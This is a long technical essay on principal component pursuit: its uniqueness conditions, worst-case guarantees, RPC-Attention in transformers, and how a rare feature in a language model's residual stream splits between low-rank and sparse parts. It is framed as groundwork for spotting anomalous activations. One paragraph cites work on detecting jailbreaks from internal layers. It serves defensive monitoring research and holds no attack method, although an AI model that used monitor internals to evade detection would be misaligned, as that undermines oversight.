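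The positions define a linear space Ω(S), which contains every matrix that is zero outside the support of S. The patterns define T(L), the space of matrices UXᵀ + YVᵀ from the previous section. To see why it is a tangent space, write L = ABᵀ, where A and B have r columns each, and change both factors slightly:

(A + εA′)(B + εB′)ᵀ = L + ε(A′Bᵀ + AB′ᵀ) + ε²A′B′ᵀ

The new matrix still has rank at most r, and to first order the change is a matrix in T(L).

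The split is unique, given the two spaces, exactly when the zero matrix is the only matrix in both.

- If a nonzero H lies in both spaces, then L + H and S − H also add up to M. L + H is still in T(L), and S − H is still in Ω(S), so nothing we know rules this split out.
- If two splits both fit the spaces, the difference between their backgrounds lies in T(L). It is also minus the difference between their error matrices, so it lies in Ω(S). When only zero lies in both, the two splits are the same.

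A matrix in T(L) can have rank up to 2r. The alternative background L + H may therefore have a higher rank than L, so someone who knew the rank of L as well as the spaces could sometimes reject it.

Whether the spaces intersect depends far more on where the errors are than on how many there are, so counting dimensions rarely shows whether they do. For an n-by-n matrix, T(L) has dimension r(2n − r). With n = 2,304 and r = 16, that is 73,472, or 1.4% of the 5.3 million entries. By this count alone, errors could fill 98% of the matrix without forcing an intersection. In the example above, however, four errors out of 16 entries were enough to destroy the background in one column.

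### Two measures of spread

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use two numbers to rule out an intersection. Let ‖X‖ be the largest singular value of X and ‖X‖∞ the largest absolute value among its entries.

- ξ(L) is the largest value of ‖X‖∞ among matrices X in T(L) with ‖X‖ ≤ 1. It is small when no matrix in the tangent space concentrates on a few entries.
- δ(S) is the largest value of ‖X‖ among matrices X in Ω(S) with ‖X‖∞ ≤ 1. It is small when no matrix on the support has a large singular value. (The 2009 paper calls this μ, which here stands for incoherence.)

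If ξ(L)δ(S) < 1, T(L) and Ω(S) share only the zero matrix. Suppose they shared a nonzero X, scaled so that ‖X‖ = 1. Since X is in T(L), its entries are at most ξ(L) in absolute value. Since X is also in Ω(S), ‖X‖ is at most δ(S) times its largest absolute entry. Therefore ‖X‖ ≤ ξ(L)δ(S) < 1, which contradicts ‖X‖ = 1.

An uncertainty principle follows at once. Every nonzero matrix M lies in its own T(M) and its own Ω(M), so those two spaces always intersect, and therefore

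ξ(M)δ(M) ≥ 1

No matrix can be both sparse with well-scattered nonzero entries and low-rank with well-spread patterns. A matrix with a single nonzero entry attains the bound, with ξ = δ = 1.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that PCP finds the split under a stronger condition. If ξ(L)δ(S) < 1/6, then L and S are the unique optimum for every λ between ξ/(1 − 4ξδ) and (1 − 3ξδ)/δ (Theorem 2). As in the random case, the result does not depend on the sizes of the errors or the singular values of the background.

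The proof builds a dual certificate as a sum of one matrix from each tangent space. The natural first guess is UVᵀ + λ·sgn(S), but each term spoils the values that the other needs, so both require corrections. ξ and δ bound how much each correction disturbs the other. Solving the resulting inequalities shows that the part of the certificate outside T(L) has largest singular value at most

δ(λ + ξ)/(1 − 2ξδ)

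and that its entries off the support are at most

ξ(1 + 2λδ)/(1 − 2ξδ)

The first must be below 1 and the second below λ. These requirements set an upper and a lower limit on λ, and some λ satisfies both exactly when (1 − 6ξδ)(1 − 2ξδ) > 0. Since the argument already assumes that ξδ is below 1/2, ξδ must be below 1/6.

In the toy example with one corrupted corner, δ = 1 and ξ = √3/2, so their product is about 0.87. This is below 1, so the tangent spaces determine the split, but it is far above 1/6, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. PCP still recovers the background, as the certificate in the previous section showed.

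### Worked numbers for a layer of width 2,304

ξ and δ are awkward to compute, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues bound them by simpler quantities. If no row or column of S has more than k nonzero entries, then δ(S) ≤ k. If inc(L) is the length of the longest row of U or V, then ξ(L) ≤ 2·inc(L). In terms of the first two incoherence conditions, inc(L) = √(μr/n) for the smallest μ that satisfies them. Substituting both bounds into Theorem 2 gives their Corollary 3, that PCP succeeds for a range of λ if

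k · inc(L) < 1/12

For a 2,304-by-2,304 matrix, √n = 48, so the smallest possible inc(L) is √r/48. Rescaled columns of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, reach this minimum. At this minimum, the condition becomes k < 4/√r. At rank 1, it allows up to three errors in each row and column, or 0.13% of the matrix. It allows one from rank 4 to rank 15, and none at rank 16 or above. With μ = 2, it allows none at rank 8 or above.

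Collecting more tokens doesn't raise the limit on errors. The 2009 paper claims that its analysis extends to rectangular matrices with n replaced by the larger dimension, which for 100,000 tokens would raise the limit at rank 1 from three errors to 26. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, argue that this is wrong and that n has to be replaced by the smaller dimension. The definition of inc(L) supports their argument, because V has only 2,304 rows however many tokens there are, so its longest row can't be shorter than √r/48. With 100,000 tokens, a limit of three errors per column would allow a coordinate to be anomalous on only three tokens.

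Corollary 3 also requires a larger weight λ than the standard 1/√n. Its lower limit on λ is always above 2·inc(L), and so more than twice the standard value. At rank 1 with three errors per row and column, λ must lie between 0.083 and 0.208, whereas 1/√n is 0.021. Candès and colleagues object that the permitted range depends on quantities the user doesn't know. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest solving the program for many values of λ and looking for ranges over which the answer stays the same. Small values put everything in S and large values put everything in L. In their example, a third stable range between these extremes gave the correct split.

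That example was a 25-by-25 matrix with rank 2 and 25 randomly placed errors. Corollary 3 can't cover even one error at this size, because it requires n above 144 to allow a single error per row and column at rank 1. PCP therefore recovered a matrix well outside the conditions that guarantee recovery.

### A less strict worst case

Hsu and colleagues use the same tangent spaces but measure them differently. For a square matrix, let α be the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of S. Let β be the sum of the largest entry of UUᵀ, the largest entry of VVᵀ, and the product of the largest Euclidean row norm of U and that of V. They prove that projecting any matrix X onto T(L), and then setting every entry outside the support of S to zero, gives a matrix whose entries have absolute values summing to at most αβ times the same sum for X. Neither step changes a matrix that lies in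 both tangent spaces, so if αβ < 1, the only such matrix is zero.

The advantage is that β can shrink faster than ξ as n grows with r fixed. If the entries of U and V all have absolute value 1/√n, then β is at most 3r/n, whereas ξ is at least √(r/n). PCP then succeeds for a suitable λ if each row and column has at most n/(15r) errors. The table gives the largest number of errors per row and column that each condition allows when n = 2,304 and the singular vectors are perfectly flat. The first two conditions guarantee only that the tangent spaces determine the split, and the last two guarantee that PCP finds it.

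| Rank | Unique if ξδ < 1 | Unique if αβ < 1 | PCP succeeds, Corollary 3 | PCP succeeds, n/(15r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 767 | 3 | 153 |
| 4 | 11 | 191 | 1 | 38 |
| 16 | 5 | 47 | 0 | 9 |

The ξδ column uses the bounds k and 2·inc(L) instead of the exact values. At the standard weight of 1/48, the conditions of Hsu and colleagues allow 16 errors per row and column for ranks up to 9.

The result also covers rectangular matrices, with separate limits on the errors per token and per coordinate. With 100,000 tokens and 2,304 coordinates, it allows up to 153 errors per token and 6,666 per coordinate at rank 1. At rank 16, these limits fall to 9 and 416.

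Better proofs could improve the constant 15, but they can't remove the bound's dependence on rank. *Non-convex Robust PCA* (Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the background is made of r all-ones blocks along the diagonal. Errors can erase one block by filling a share 1/r of each row and column that passes through it. At rank 16 and width 2,304, each block is 144 by 144, so 144 errors in each of its rows are enough.

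Half that number, 72 errors per row and column, is enough to make the split ambiguous. If the two off-diagonal quarters of a block of ones are set to zero, the result could be a block of ones with errors of −1 in those quarters, or a block whose off-diagonal quarters were −1 and had errors of +1. Both explanations have the same rank and the same number of errors in each row and column. For perfectly flat backgrounds, the true worst-case limit at rank 16 may be higher than 9, but any guarantee that covers backgrounds like this one must stay below 72.

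AltProj, the faster nonconvex method from Netrapalli and colleagues, has a worst-case guarantee of the same form with a larger constant. The guarantee holds when errors affect at most 1/(512μr) of the entries in each row and column. At width 2,304, this allows at most four errors per row at rank 1 and none at rank 5 or above.

### Which guarantee applies to a structured anomaly

Theorem 1.1 allows errors in a fixed share of the matrix's entries, even as the rank grows towards its limit. Corollary 3 limits the share to 1/(12√(nr)), which vanishes as the matrix grows. The n/(15r) condition allows a fixed share at any given rank, but that share is smaller than in the random case by roughly a factor of the rank. Hsu and colleagues call narrowing this gap an open problem.

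Theorem 1.1 can allow more errors because it covers nearly all arrangements of them instead of every one. Erasing one of the 16 blocks takes 20,736 errors, only 0.4% of the matrix. A random draw would almost never produce that pattern, but an adversary could, and so could a feature that affects the same coordinates every time it fires. Deliberately placed and structured anomalies therefore need the worst-case conditions. If they violate those conditions too, only a calculation or an experiment can show what PCP does.

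A real matrix might contain both scattered errors and a structured anomaly. *Low-rank Matrix Recovery from Errors and Erasures* (Chen, Jalali and colleagues, 2011) proves a guarantee for this mixture. It allows random errors in a fixed share of the entries, plus adversarial errors in each row and column, up to a constant times n/(μr(log n)⁴). At n = 2,304, (log n)⁴ is about 3,600, so the theorem allows no adversarial errors unless the unspecified constant is above 1.5.

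Researchers still use both kinds of assumption. *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (2026) assumes incoherence and random error positions. *The Masked Matrix Separation Problem* (2025) extends the 2009 deterministic analysis to a case where another matrix multiplies one of the parts.

### An anomaly that fills a whole row

No method can separate the background from the anomaly if the anomaly affects all d coordinates of token i and the background has rank at least 1. Let v be any nonzero combination of the background's row patterns, and let H be the matrix with v in row i and zeros elsewhere.

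1. H is zero outside row i. The support of S includes all of row i, so H is in Ω(S).
2. Every row of H is a combination of the background's row patterns. H therefore has the form YVᵀ and is in T(L).
3. H isn't zero, so the two tangent spaces intersect.

In this case, knowing the rank doesn't help. The rows of L + H are still combinations of the background's r patterns, so L + H has rank at most r, and S − H has no errors in new positions. Since v is arbitrary, row i of the background could be any combination of the r patterns, including zero. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010) likewise note in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* that nothing is left to recover once an entire data point is corrupt.

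For example, suppose every clean row of the toy background is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), and token 3's row is (6, 1, 3, 2). The true background there might be (1, 1, 1, 1) with an anomaly of (5, 0, 2, 1), or (3, 3, 3, 3) with an anomaly of (3, −2, 0, −1), or any other multiple with a matching anomaly. All these anomalies have the same component perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1), namely (3, −2, 0, −1). So if the background's row patterns can be recovered from the other tokens, the data determine the part of the anomaly perpendicular to those patterns, but not how much of the rest of the row belongs to the anomaly.

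The same problem can occur when an anomaly misses a few coordinates. If fewer than r entries of row i are clean, some nonzero combination of the r patterns is zero at every clean entry, because there are more coefficients than conditions. Putting that combination in row i gives a matrix in both tangent spaces, as before. With a rank-16 background and 2,304 coordinates, this happens whenever an anomaly touches at least 2,289 coordinates of a token. A feature direction with no zero coordinates touches all 2,304 coordinates of any token it fires on, so it causes the problem even if it fires on only one token in the matrix.

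## Principal component pursuit inside attention layers

Few published studies apply PCP or any other form of robust PCA directly to a network's internal activations. The most developed attempt, Teo and Nguyen's *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2024), rebuilds a transformer's attention layer around a few steps of the PCP algorithm. The resulting models were slightly more accurate on both clean and corrupted data, but that doesn't show that the layer separated a background from anomalies. At the paper's settings, solving PCP exactly would never identify any anomalies.

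### Self-attention read as kernel PCA

An attention layer applies three learned linear maps to each token's activation, which give a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i, the layer takes the inner product of qᵢ with every key and divides by √D, where D is the length of a key. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

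hᵢ = Σⱼ softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ/√D) vⱼ

Stacking the keys gives the key matrix K, which has one row per token and D columns. Most layers run several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own K.

Kernel PCA uses a nonlinear map φ to place every data point in a larger feature space and then does PCA there. Teo and Nguyen treat the keys as the data and a query as a new point. With a suitable φ, the query's coordinates along the principal axes are a sum weighted by exactly the softmax weights above. This sum matches the attention output if the values equal certain numbers computed from the eigenvectors of the keys' Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of keys in feature space. A real transformer learns its values, so the theory applies only if training moves them towards those numbers. As evidence, Teo and Nguyen showed that a projection error falls during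 training, and that vectors computed from the learned values behave like eigenvectors.

Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, found that neither piece of evidence holds up. They compared the learned values with the predicted ones in ten vision transformers. Even with the columns matched in the most favourable order, the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. In nine language encoders it ranged from 0.21 to 0.57. The projection error fell mainly because the attention outputs shrank. The eigenvalues averaged less than 0.0001, whereas Teo and Nguyen had reported an average of about 40. When eigenvalues are that small, even randomly perturbed directions seem to pass the eigenvector check. Sarıtaş and Yıldız had to standardise the keys in some models to keep the calculation stable, but this changed the eigenvalues by a factor far too small to explain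 the gap.

A different link between attention and PCA has firmer support. In *Attention-based PCA*, Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026) analyse a simplified attention layer with one learned vector, trained to rebuild Gaussian tokens from one another. They prove that the vector converges to the direction of the first principal component. In the limit of an infinitely long prompt, the trained layer projects every token onto that component, so its output has rank 1. The result covers only ordinary PCA on clean data, but it gives some reason to expect that attention can stand in for a low-rank approximation, which is how Teo and Nguyen use it.

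### What the modified layer computes

Attention with Robust Principal Components (RPC-Attention) rests on the argument that if attention performs PCA on the keys, it should share PCA's sensitivity to gross errors. The method is meant to use PCP to split the key matrix K into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S, and then output L. Even if attention does perform kernel PCA, the argument has a gap, because kernel PCA seeks structure in the feature space, whereas this split seeks low-rank structure in K itself.

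The original PCP algorithm would require an SVD in every iteration, so Teo and Nguyen replace that step with self-attention, citing earlier findings that attention outputs tend towards low rank. They keep PCP's updates of S and Y, with K in place of M. Each iteration first updates S. It then sets L to the output of softmax attention with K − S − Y/β as both the queries and the keys, where β is again the step parameter. Finally, it updates Y.

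The layer stops after two to six passes, far fewer than the hundreds of iterations that PCP needed for the airport video. Attention doesn't shrink singular values the way the PCP step it replaces does, so the convergence proof for PCP doesn't apply. The minus sign before Y/β should be a plus, and the 2009 preprint has the same error.

Teo and Nguyen tuned λ for accuracy and chose 3 when every layer used the method and 4 when only the first layer did. In a vision transformer that cuts an image into 196 patches and adds one summary token, K has 197 rows, so the standard choice would be far smaller, at λ = 1/√197, or about 0.07.

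When λ is above 1, PCP separates nothing, because its exact solution is L = K and S = 0 for every K, however badly corrupted. The nuclear norm of a matrix is never larger than the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so moving a nonzero S into L raises the nuclear norm by at most ‖S‖₁ and removes the larger penalty λ‖S‖₁. In the 4-by-4 example with an extra 20 in the corner, the objective at λ = 4 is 84 for the correct split and 24 for leaving everything in L.

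RPC-Attention doesn't solve the program exactly, so S could still have nonzero entries when it stops. But the threshold for S, λ/β, is very high. Teo and Nguyen set 1/β to four times the average absolute value of the entries in K. If L starts at zero and λ = 4, the first pass moves an entry into S only if its absolute value is more than 16 times that average. For Gaussian entries, that is nearly 13 standard deviations.

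Suppose that S stays at zero for two passes. The first pass computes ordinary symmetric attention on K, with output L₁, and sets Y/β to K − L₁. The second pass applies attention to K − (K − L₁) = L₁, so the two-pass version runs attention twice, the second time on its own output. With more passes, Y accumulates the mismatch and more entries may cross the threshold. Teo and Nguyen don't report how many nonzero entries S had or what rank L had. They also don't include a control with S fixed at zero, which would show whether the sparse part contributes anything.

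The method adds no parameters. Six passes in the first layer raised training time per image from 0.079 to 0.085 seconds and test time from 0.010 to 0.011. With two passes in all 12 layers, training took 0.092 seconds per image and testing took 0.017, which is 70% longer than testing without the method.

### Accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked data

In the main experiments, Teo and Nguyen trained a small vision transformer, with 12 layers and 5.2 million parameters, on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. The baseline was the same model with symmetric attention, in which the queries equal the keys. They averaged all results over five training runs but didn't report the spread between runs. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

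| Test images | Baseline | Six passes, first layer | Two passes, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet-1K | 70.44 | 71.49 | 70.59 |
| ImageNet-C: 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog | 41.45 | 42.76 | 41.64 |
| ImageNet-R: artistic renditions | 28.98 | 30.03 | 29.23 |
| ImageNet-A: images selected to be hard | 6.51 | 7.33 | 7.55 |
| FGSM: attack with one gradient step | 23.38 | 27.22 | 29.20 |
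| PGD: attack with 20 gradient steps | 4.98 | 5.20 | 6.12 |
| SPSA: attack without gradients | 47.94 | 48.75 | 51.01 |

RPC-Attention beats its baseline on every row, but its lead reflects better performance in general, since ordinary corruption hurts both models almost equally. From clean images to ImageNet-C, the baseline loses 29.0 points and the six-pass model loses 28.7. In a language experiment with similar results, Teo and Nguyen used four passes in the first four layers of a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and attacked the test text by replacing random words with "AAA". Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 7.96 for the baseline (from 36.36 to 44.32) and by 7.90 for RPC-Attention (from 35.26 to 43.16).

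The results under adversarial attack are better evidence of added robustness. With two passes in every layer, accuracy under FGSM rose by 5.8 points, although clean accuracy barely changed. Accuracy also rose by 3 points under SPSA, which uses no gradients. This suggests that the gains don't come only from the iterative layer making gradients less useful to the attacker. When Teo and Nguyen added four passes to the first layer of FAN, an architecture designed for robustness, accuracy under PGD rose from 2.92% to 6.25%. The gains were smaller in a larger vision transformer, at 0.1 points on clean images and 1.1 under FGSM.

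The choice of baseline also matters. Most transformers use separate queries and keys, and the small model with that kind of attention scored 72.11% on clean images without RPC-Attention. It outperformed all the symmetric models with RPC-Attention on clean images, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Adding four passes of the algorithm to its first layer raised clean accuracy by 0.23 points and lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 0.18 points. Teo and Nguyen attribute this weak effect to the algorithm being designed for one corrupted matrix, whereas the queries and keys here are two separate matrices.

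Some of the largest gains came from using RPC-Attention only while fine-tuning pretrained language models. On SST-2, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, one model's validation accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.3%, but another's rose only from 69.4% to 70.6%. These tests used clean text, so they provide little evidence about removing errors.

### Do the gains come from separating anomalies?

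In an appendix, Teo and Nguyen state the assumptions behind PCP's guarantee, incoherence and uniformly random error positions, and call them minimal, but they test neither. Theorem 1.1 would guarantee little here anyway, because its rank limit for a 197-by-64 key matrix is 2 even if μ and the unknown constant are both 1.

The corruptions also violate PCP's assumption that errors are sparse and scattered. Each key is a linear function of a token's whole activation vector, so one bad pixel generally changes every entry in its patch's row of K. Replacing a word with "AAA" does the same to that word's row, so the split into low-rank and sparse parts isn't unique in either case. Fog is even further from a few scattered errors, since it changes the whole image. Yet of the 15 corruptions, the six-pass model gained the most on fog, 3.7 points. It gained 1.8 points on impulse noise, which grossly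 corrupts scattered pixels and is the closest match to the errors PCP assumes.

One benchmark, ImageNet-O, does involve anomalies. It tests whether a model can flag images from classes it never saw in training. RPC-Attention raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 17.4 to 20.3 out of 100. But the anomaly score was the model's lack of confidence in its best guess, so the detection didn't use S directly.

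Sarıtaş and Yıldız accept the improvements and suggest that they come from combining PCP with attention as a low-rank approximator. The calculation for λ above 1 makes PCP's contribution doubtful, but the low-rank approximation could be enough by itself. The method in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) has no sparse part. It adds a training penalty that pushes a network's representations towards a lower-dimensional subspace, which made them more robust to both random and adversarial perturbations.

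Later work hasn't settled the matter. Sarıtaş and Yıldız tested the kernel theory but didn't rerun the robustness benchmarks. *Your Attention Matters* (2025) compared five kinds of attention in vision transformers on noisy and corrupted inputs, but didn't include RPC-Attention. The most robust was doubly stochastic attention, in which the weights each token gives sum to 1, and so do the weights it receives. The link with attention led Quan, Suykens and Patrinos to develop new theory about PCA itself in *Rethinking PCA Through Duality* (2025).

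### Other splits of activations

*Exploiting Low-dimensional Structures to Enhance DNN Based Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2016) applied robust PCA to the probabilities that a speech recogniser's network assigned to senones, which are small units of speech sound. It treated the low-rank part as a cleaned-up version and the sparse part as noise. The average rank fell from 36.6 to 7.6 for outputs in the "correct" class and from 45.5 to 11.7 for those in the "incorrect" class. The higher rank of the incorrect outputs fits the idea that errors add irregular structure. But a method that penalises rank will lower it whether or not the removed part is noise, so the fall alone doesn't show that the sparse part is noise.

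Engineers more often use sparse-plus-low-rank splits to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and *GEAR* (2024) compresses this cache into a coarsely rounded copy, a low-rank correction and a sparse matrix of outliers. It picks out the outliers vector by vector and fits the low-rank part to what remains after subtracting them and the rounded copy. *Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression* (2025) smooths the cache along the sequence with a frequency filter and keeps the tokens that deviate most from the smooth version. Both methods need to preserve the model's output, which doesn't require a unique or meaningful split. *Scatterbrain* (2021), which approximates the matrix of attention weights, discusses robust PCA but argues that even a variant needing less computation takes too many iterations to run at every training step. *OATS* (Zhang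 and Papyan, 2025) splits the model's weights, which doesn't identify which inputs are unusual. The compression and fine-tuning methods that Adomaityte and colleagues cite as a motivation for their theory also split the weights.

The method most similar to PCP on the residual stream is a trained model. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues place a small low-rank bottleneck beside an SAE to absorb dense structure that the SAE represents poorly. The background is low-rank, as in PCP, but the other component is sparse in a learned dictionary, so PCP's guarantees for entry-sparse errors don't apply.

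Researchers looking for anomalies in language models have mostly used other methods. One of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the trusted prompts vary a lot. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) reduced activations to a few factors with a tensor decomposition, which extends low-rank factorisation to arrays with more than two dimensions. It then trained simple classifiers to recognise jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, using 240 labelled prompts for one model and 400 for another. Unlike PCP, this approach needs labelled examples of attacks.

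## One rare feature in a 2,304-dimensional residual stream

None of these guarantees cover an anomaly that fills whole rows, but we can work out by hand what PCP does in the simplest case. Suppose a network adds a unit feature direction v with the same strength a on k of N tokens, and the activation matrix M contains nothing else. Then k rows of M equal av and the rest are zero. M has rank 1, so it could be classed as background, but if k is small, most of its entries are zero, so it could also be classed as an anomaly.

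We take N = 100,000 and d = 2,304, the width that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The standard weight is then λ = 1/√N ≈ 0.0032.

### Comparing the two costs

If PCP puts the whole matrix in L, the cost is its only singular value, a√k. If PCP puts everything in S, the cost is λ‖S‖₁ = ak‖v‖₁/√N, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates. S is therefore cheaper when

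k < N/‖v‖₁²

For a unit vector, ‖v‖₁ ranges from 1, when v lies along a single coordinate, to √d = 48, when all coordinates have the same absolute value. A random direction, drawn by rescaling d independent Gaussian numbers to unit length, has ‖v‖₁ ≈ √(2d/π) ≈ 38, near the top of this range. Putting a feature with such a direction in S adds less to the objective than putting it in L only if the feature fires on fewer than πN/(2d), or about 68, tokens. If the feature's direction lies along one coordinate, putting it in S adds less at every firing rate below 100%.

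The table gives the costs in units of a.

| Tokens with the feature | Cost in L | Cost in S, random direction | Cost in S, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| 68 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 121 | 3.2 |
| 90,000 | 300 | 10,900 | 285 |

The penalty for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens in a random direction is almost four times as large in S as in L. But S has the lower penalty for a feature that fires on 90% of tokens along one coordinate, even though that feature is not rare.

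### The exact thresholds

We have compared the objective's value for only two of the possible splits. To find out when either is optimal, we need a dual certificate Λ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state that a split is optimal if and only if some Λ is a subgradient of both terms of the objective.

Start with everything in S, so that L = 0. The subgradients of the nuclear norm at zero are all the matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1. On the support, Λ must equal λ times the sign of each entry. If v has no zero coordinates, this fixes k full rows of Λ, each equal to λ·sgn(v), and the largest singular value of that block is λ√(kd). Nonzero entries elsewhere can't make the largest singular value smaller, so we set them to zero. The whole anomaly therefore goes into S if and only if λ√(kd) ≤ 1, or

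k ≤ N/d ≈ 43

If v has only s nonzero coordinates, s replaces d, and the limit is N/s tokens. The support can then contain at most N entries, which is an average of one per token, or 1/d (0.043%) of the matrix. If the errors had random positions and random signs, the same test with L = 0 would leave them all in S until they filled about 75% of a matrix this size. The structured anomaly reaches its limit much sooner because its rows all have the same sign pattern, which produces one large singular value.

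Now put everything in L, so that S = 0. Λ may then have any entries between −λ and λ. It must also have the form UVᵀ + W, and here UVᵀ has the entries v_j/√k on the k tokens and zeros elsewhere. Taking W = 0 works if the largest of these is at most λ, which means

k ≥ N · max v_j²

No other W does better, because each column of W must sum to zero over the k tokens, so W can't bring every entry in a column closer to zero. The condition is therefore necessary and sufficient when the feature has the same strength on all k tokens. If the strengths vary, k becomes the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, and the condition is still sufficient but may not be necessary. The limit for S doesn't depend on the strengths.

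For a random direction with 2,304 coordinates, the largest squared coordinate is typically about 13/d, so the feature goes entirely into L at about 570 tokens or more. The common approximation (2 ln d)/d gives a more cautious threshold of 670. For a perfectly flat direction, the largest squared coordinate is 1/d, and the feature switches directly from S to L at 43 tokens. For a direction along one coordinate, both thresholds are at N.

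### Between 43 and 570 tokens

Between the thresholds, PCP splits a random direction. Since the k rows are identical, an optimal split gives them all the same row ℓ in L. The problem is then to minimise

√k‖ℓ‖ + λk‖av − ℓ‖₁

where ‖ℓ‖ is the Euclidean length of ℓ. The solution cuts off the largest entries of av at a cap c = ‖ℓ‖√(k/N). L gets the clipped vector and S gets the excess. This table shows how much of the feature ends up in L, measured along v.

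| Tokens with the feature | Share of the feature in L |
|---|---|
| 43 or fewer | 0% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 68 | 53% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 96% |
| about 570 or more | 100% |

At 68 tokens, where the simple comparison found a tie, this mixed split has an objective value 8% lower than either extreme. At 200 tokens, S still has nonzero values in about 90 coordinates of every affected row. These are enough to identify the tokens, but they would give a poor estimate of the feature's direction.

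The thresholds, expressed as firing rates, don't change with more data. At the standard weight, they are about 0.04% and 0.57% for any N larger than d, so a random direction that fires on 1% of tokens becomes background even in a matrix of ten million tokens.

### Rotating the coordinates changes the answer

PCP puts a feature that fires on 1,000 tokens along one coordinate entirely in S. If we rotate the 2,304 coordinates at random, PCP puts the same feature entirely in L. The rotation changes ‖S‖₁ but preserves every singular value and every distance and angle between tokens. It is also easy to undo, so the original and rotated matrices hold the same information.

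One can also rotate the residual stream and its weights together without changing the model's behaviour if each block begins with a normalisation step that only divides the vector by its length, according to a theorem restated in *QuaRot* (2024). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to handle networks whose normalisation does more than this. Many networks also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale after normalising, but the next weight matrix can absorb those scales. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the all-ones direction, but one can move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

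Gemma 2 is an exception. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) describes its attention block as normalising both before and after attention, with learned scales each time. The scales of the second normalisation act directly on what the block adds to the residual stream, with no weight matrix in between to absorb them. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotating the weights in such a network changes its function unless all the scales are equal. Gemma 2's architecture therefore distinguishes between coordinates, although this doesn't show that its features line up with those coordinates.

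### Are the coordinates of the residual stream special?

PCP's dependence on coordinates could be an advantage if trained networks tended to put each feature in a few coordinates. There is good evidence that features align somewhat with coordinates, but much less than they would if each coordinate held one feature.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value, the paper's threshold for an outlier. The paper also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for Gaussian numbers and higher when extreme values are more common. If every feature had a random direction, a token's coordinates should look like Gaussian samples. Their kurtosis was far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation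 of the activations.

This alignment wasn't necessary for the model's performance. Elhage and colleagues trained another version with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and it performed as well as the original. In that version, the stream's coordinates had a kurtosis of about 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. The researchers ruled out normalisation as the cause of the alignment and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, but did not claim to have proved it.

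Later work supports that suspicion. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that Adam scales each coordinate's update using that coordinate's squared gradient, and squaring coordinate by coordinate doesn't commute with rotation. Gradient descent and the newer algorithm Muon don't depend on the choice of basis in Singh's setting, which concerns rotations inside factored weight matrices, not the residual stream. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports a direct test on the residual stream, in which the special coordinates disappeared when a 12-million-parameter model was trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

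Newer models may therefore differ. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 was pretrained with a variant of Muon. But developers who use Muon typically still use Adam for parameters such as embeddings, so the preference might not vanish.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement of how strong the alignment is. It compares 12 language models from six families. For each coordinate of one model, the study found the most correlated coordinate of another model on one set of sentences, then measured their correlation on a different set. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original coordinates scored higher in all 12 model pairs. They also matched linguistic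 features, such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of a word's meaning, slightly better than rotated ones did.

De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token, so a few enormous values at the start of each sequence don't explain this result. It also seems to be mostly learned. In a separate comparison of Pythia models, the advantage over rotated coordinates averaged 0.003 before training (not statistically significant) and 0.014 at the end of training.

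They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did far better than the original coordinates. A single rotation fitted to 16 linguistic tasks at once worked about as well as a separate one for each task. So one set of coordinates can suit many features, but finding it this way requires labels for those features, which someone looking for unknown anomalies doesn't have.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, provides evidence that many different sets of directions can represent a network's features. Oskin compared two 12-layer models trained from different random seeds, after aligning them by the directions from which they read their predictions. Their intermediate concepts occupied nearly perpendicular sets of directions. Oskin could also choose a random set of directions before training and get a model to adopt it, with no loss of quality on later tests. These experiments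 don't measure how many coordinates a feature occupies, but they give little reason to expect that an anomaly will fit the coordinates PCP uses.

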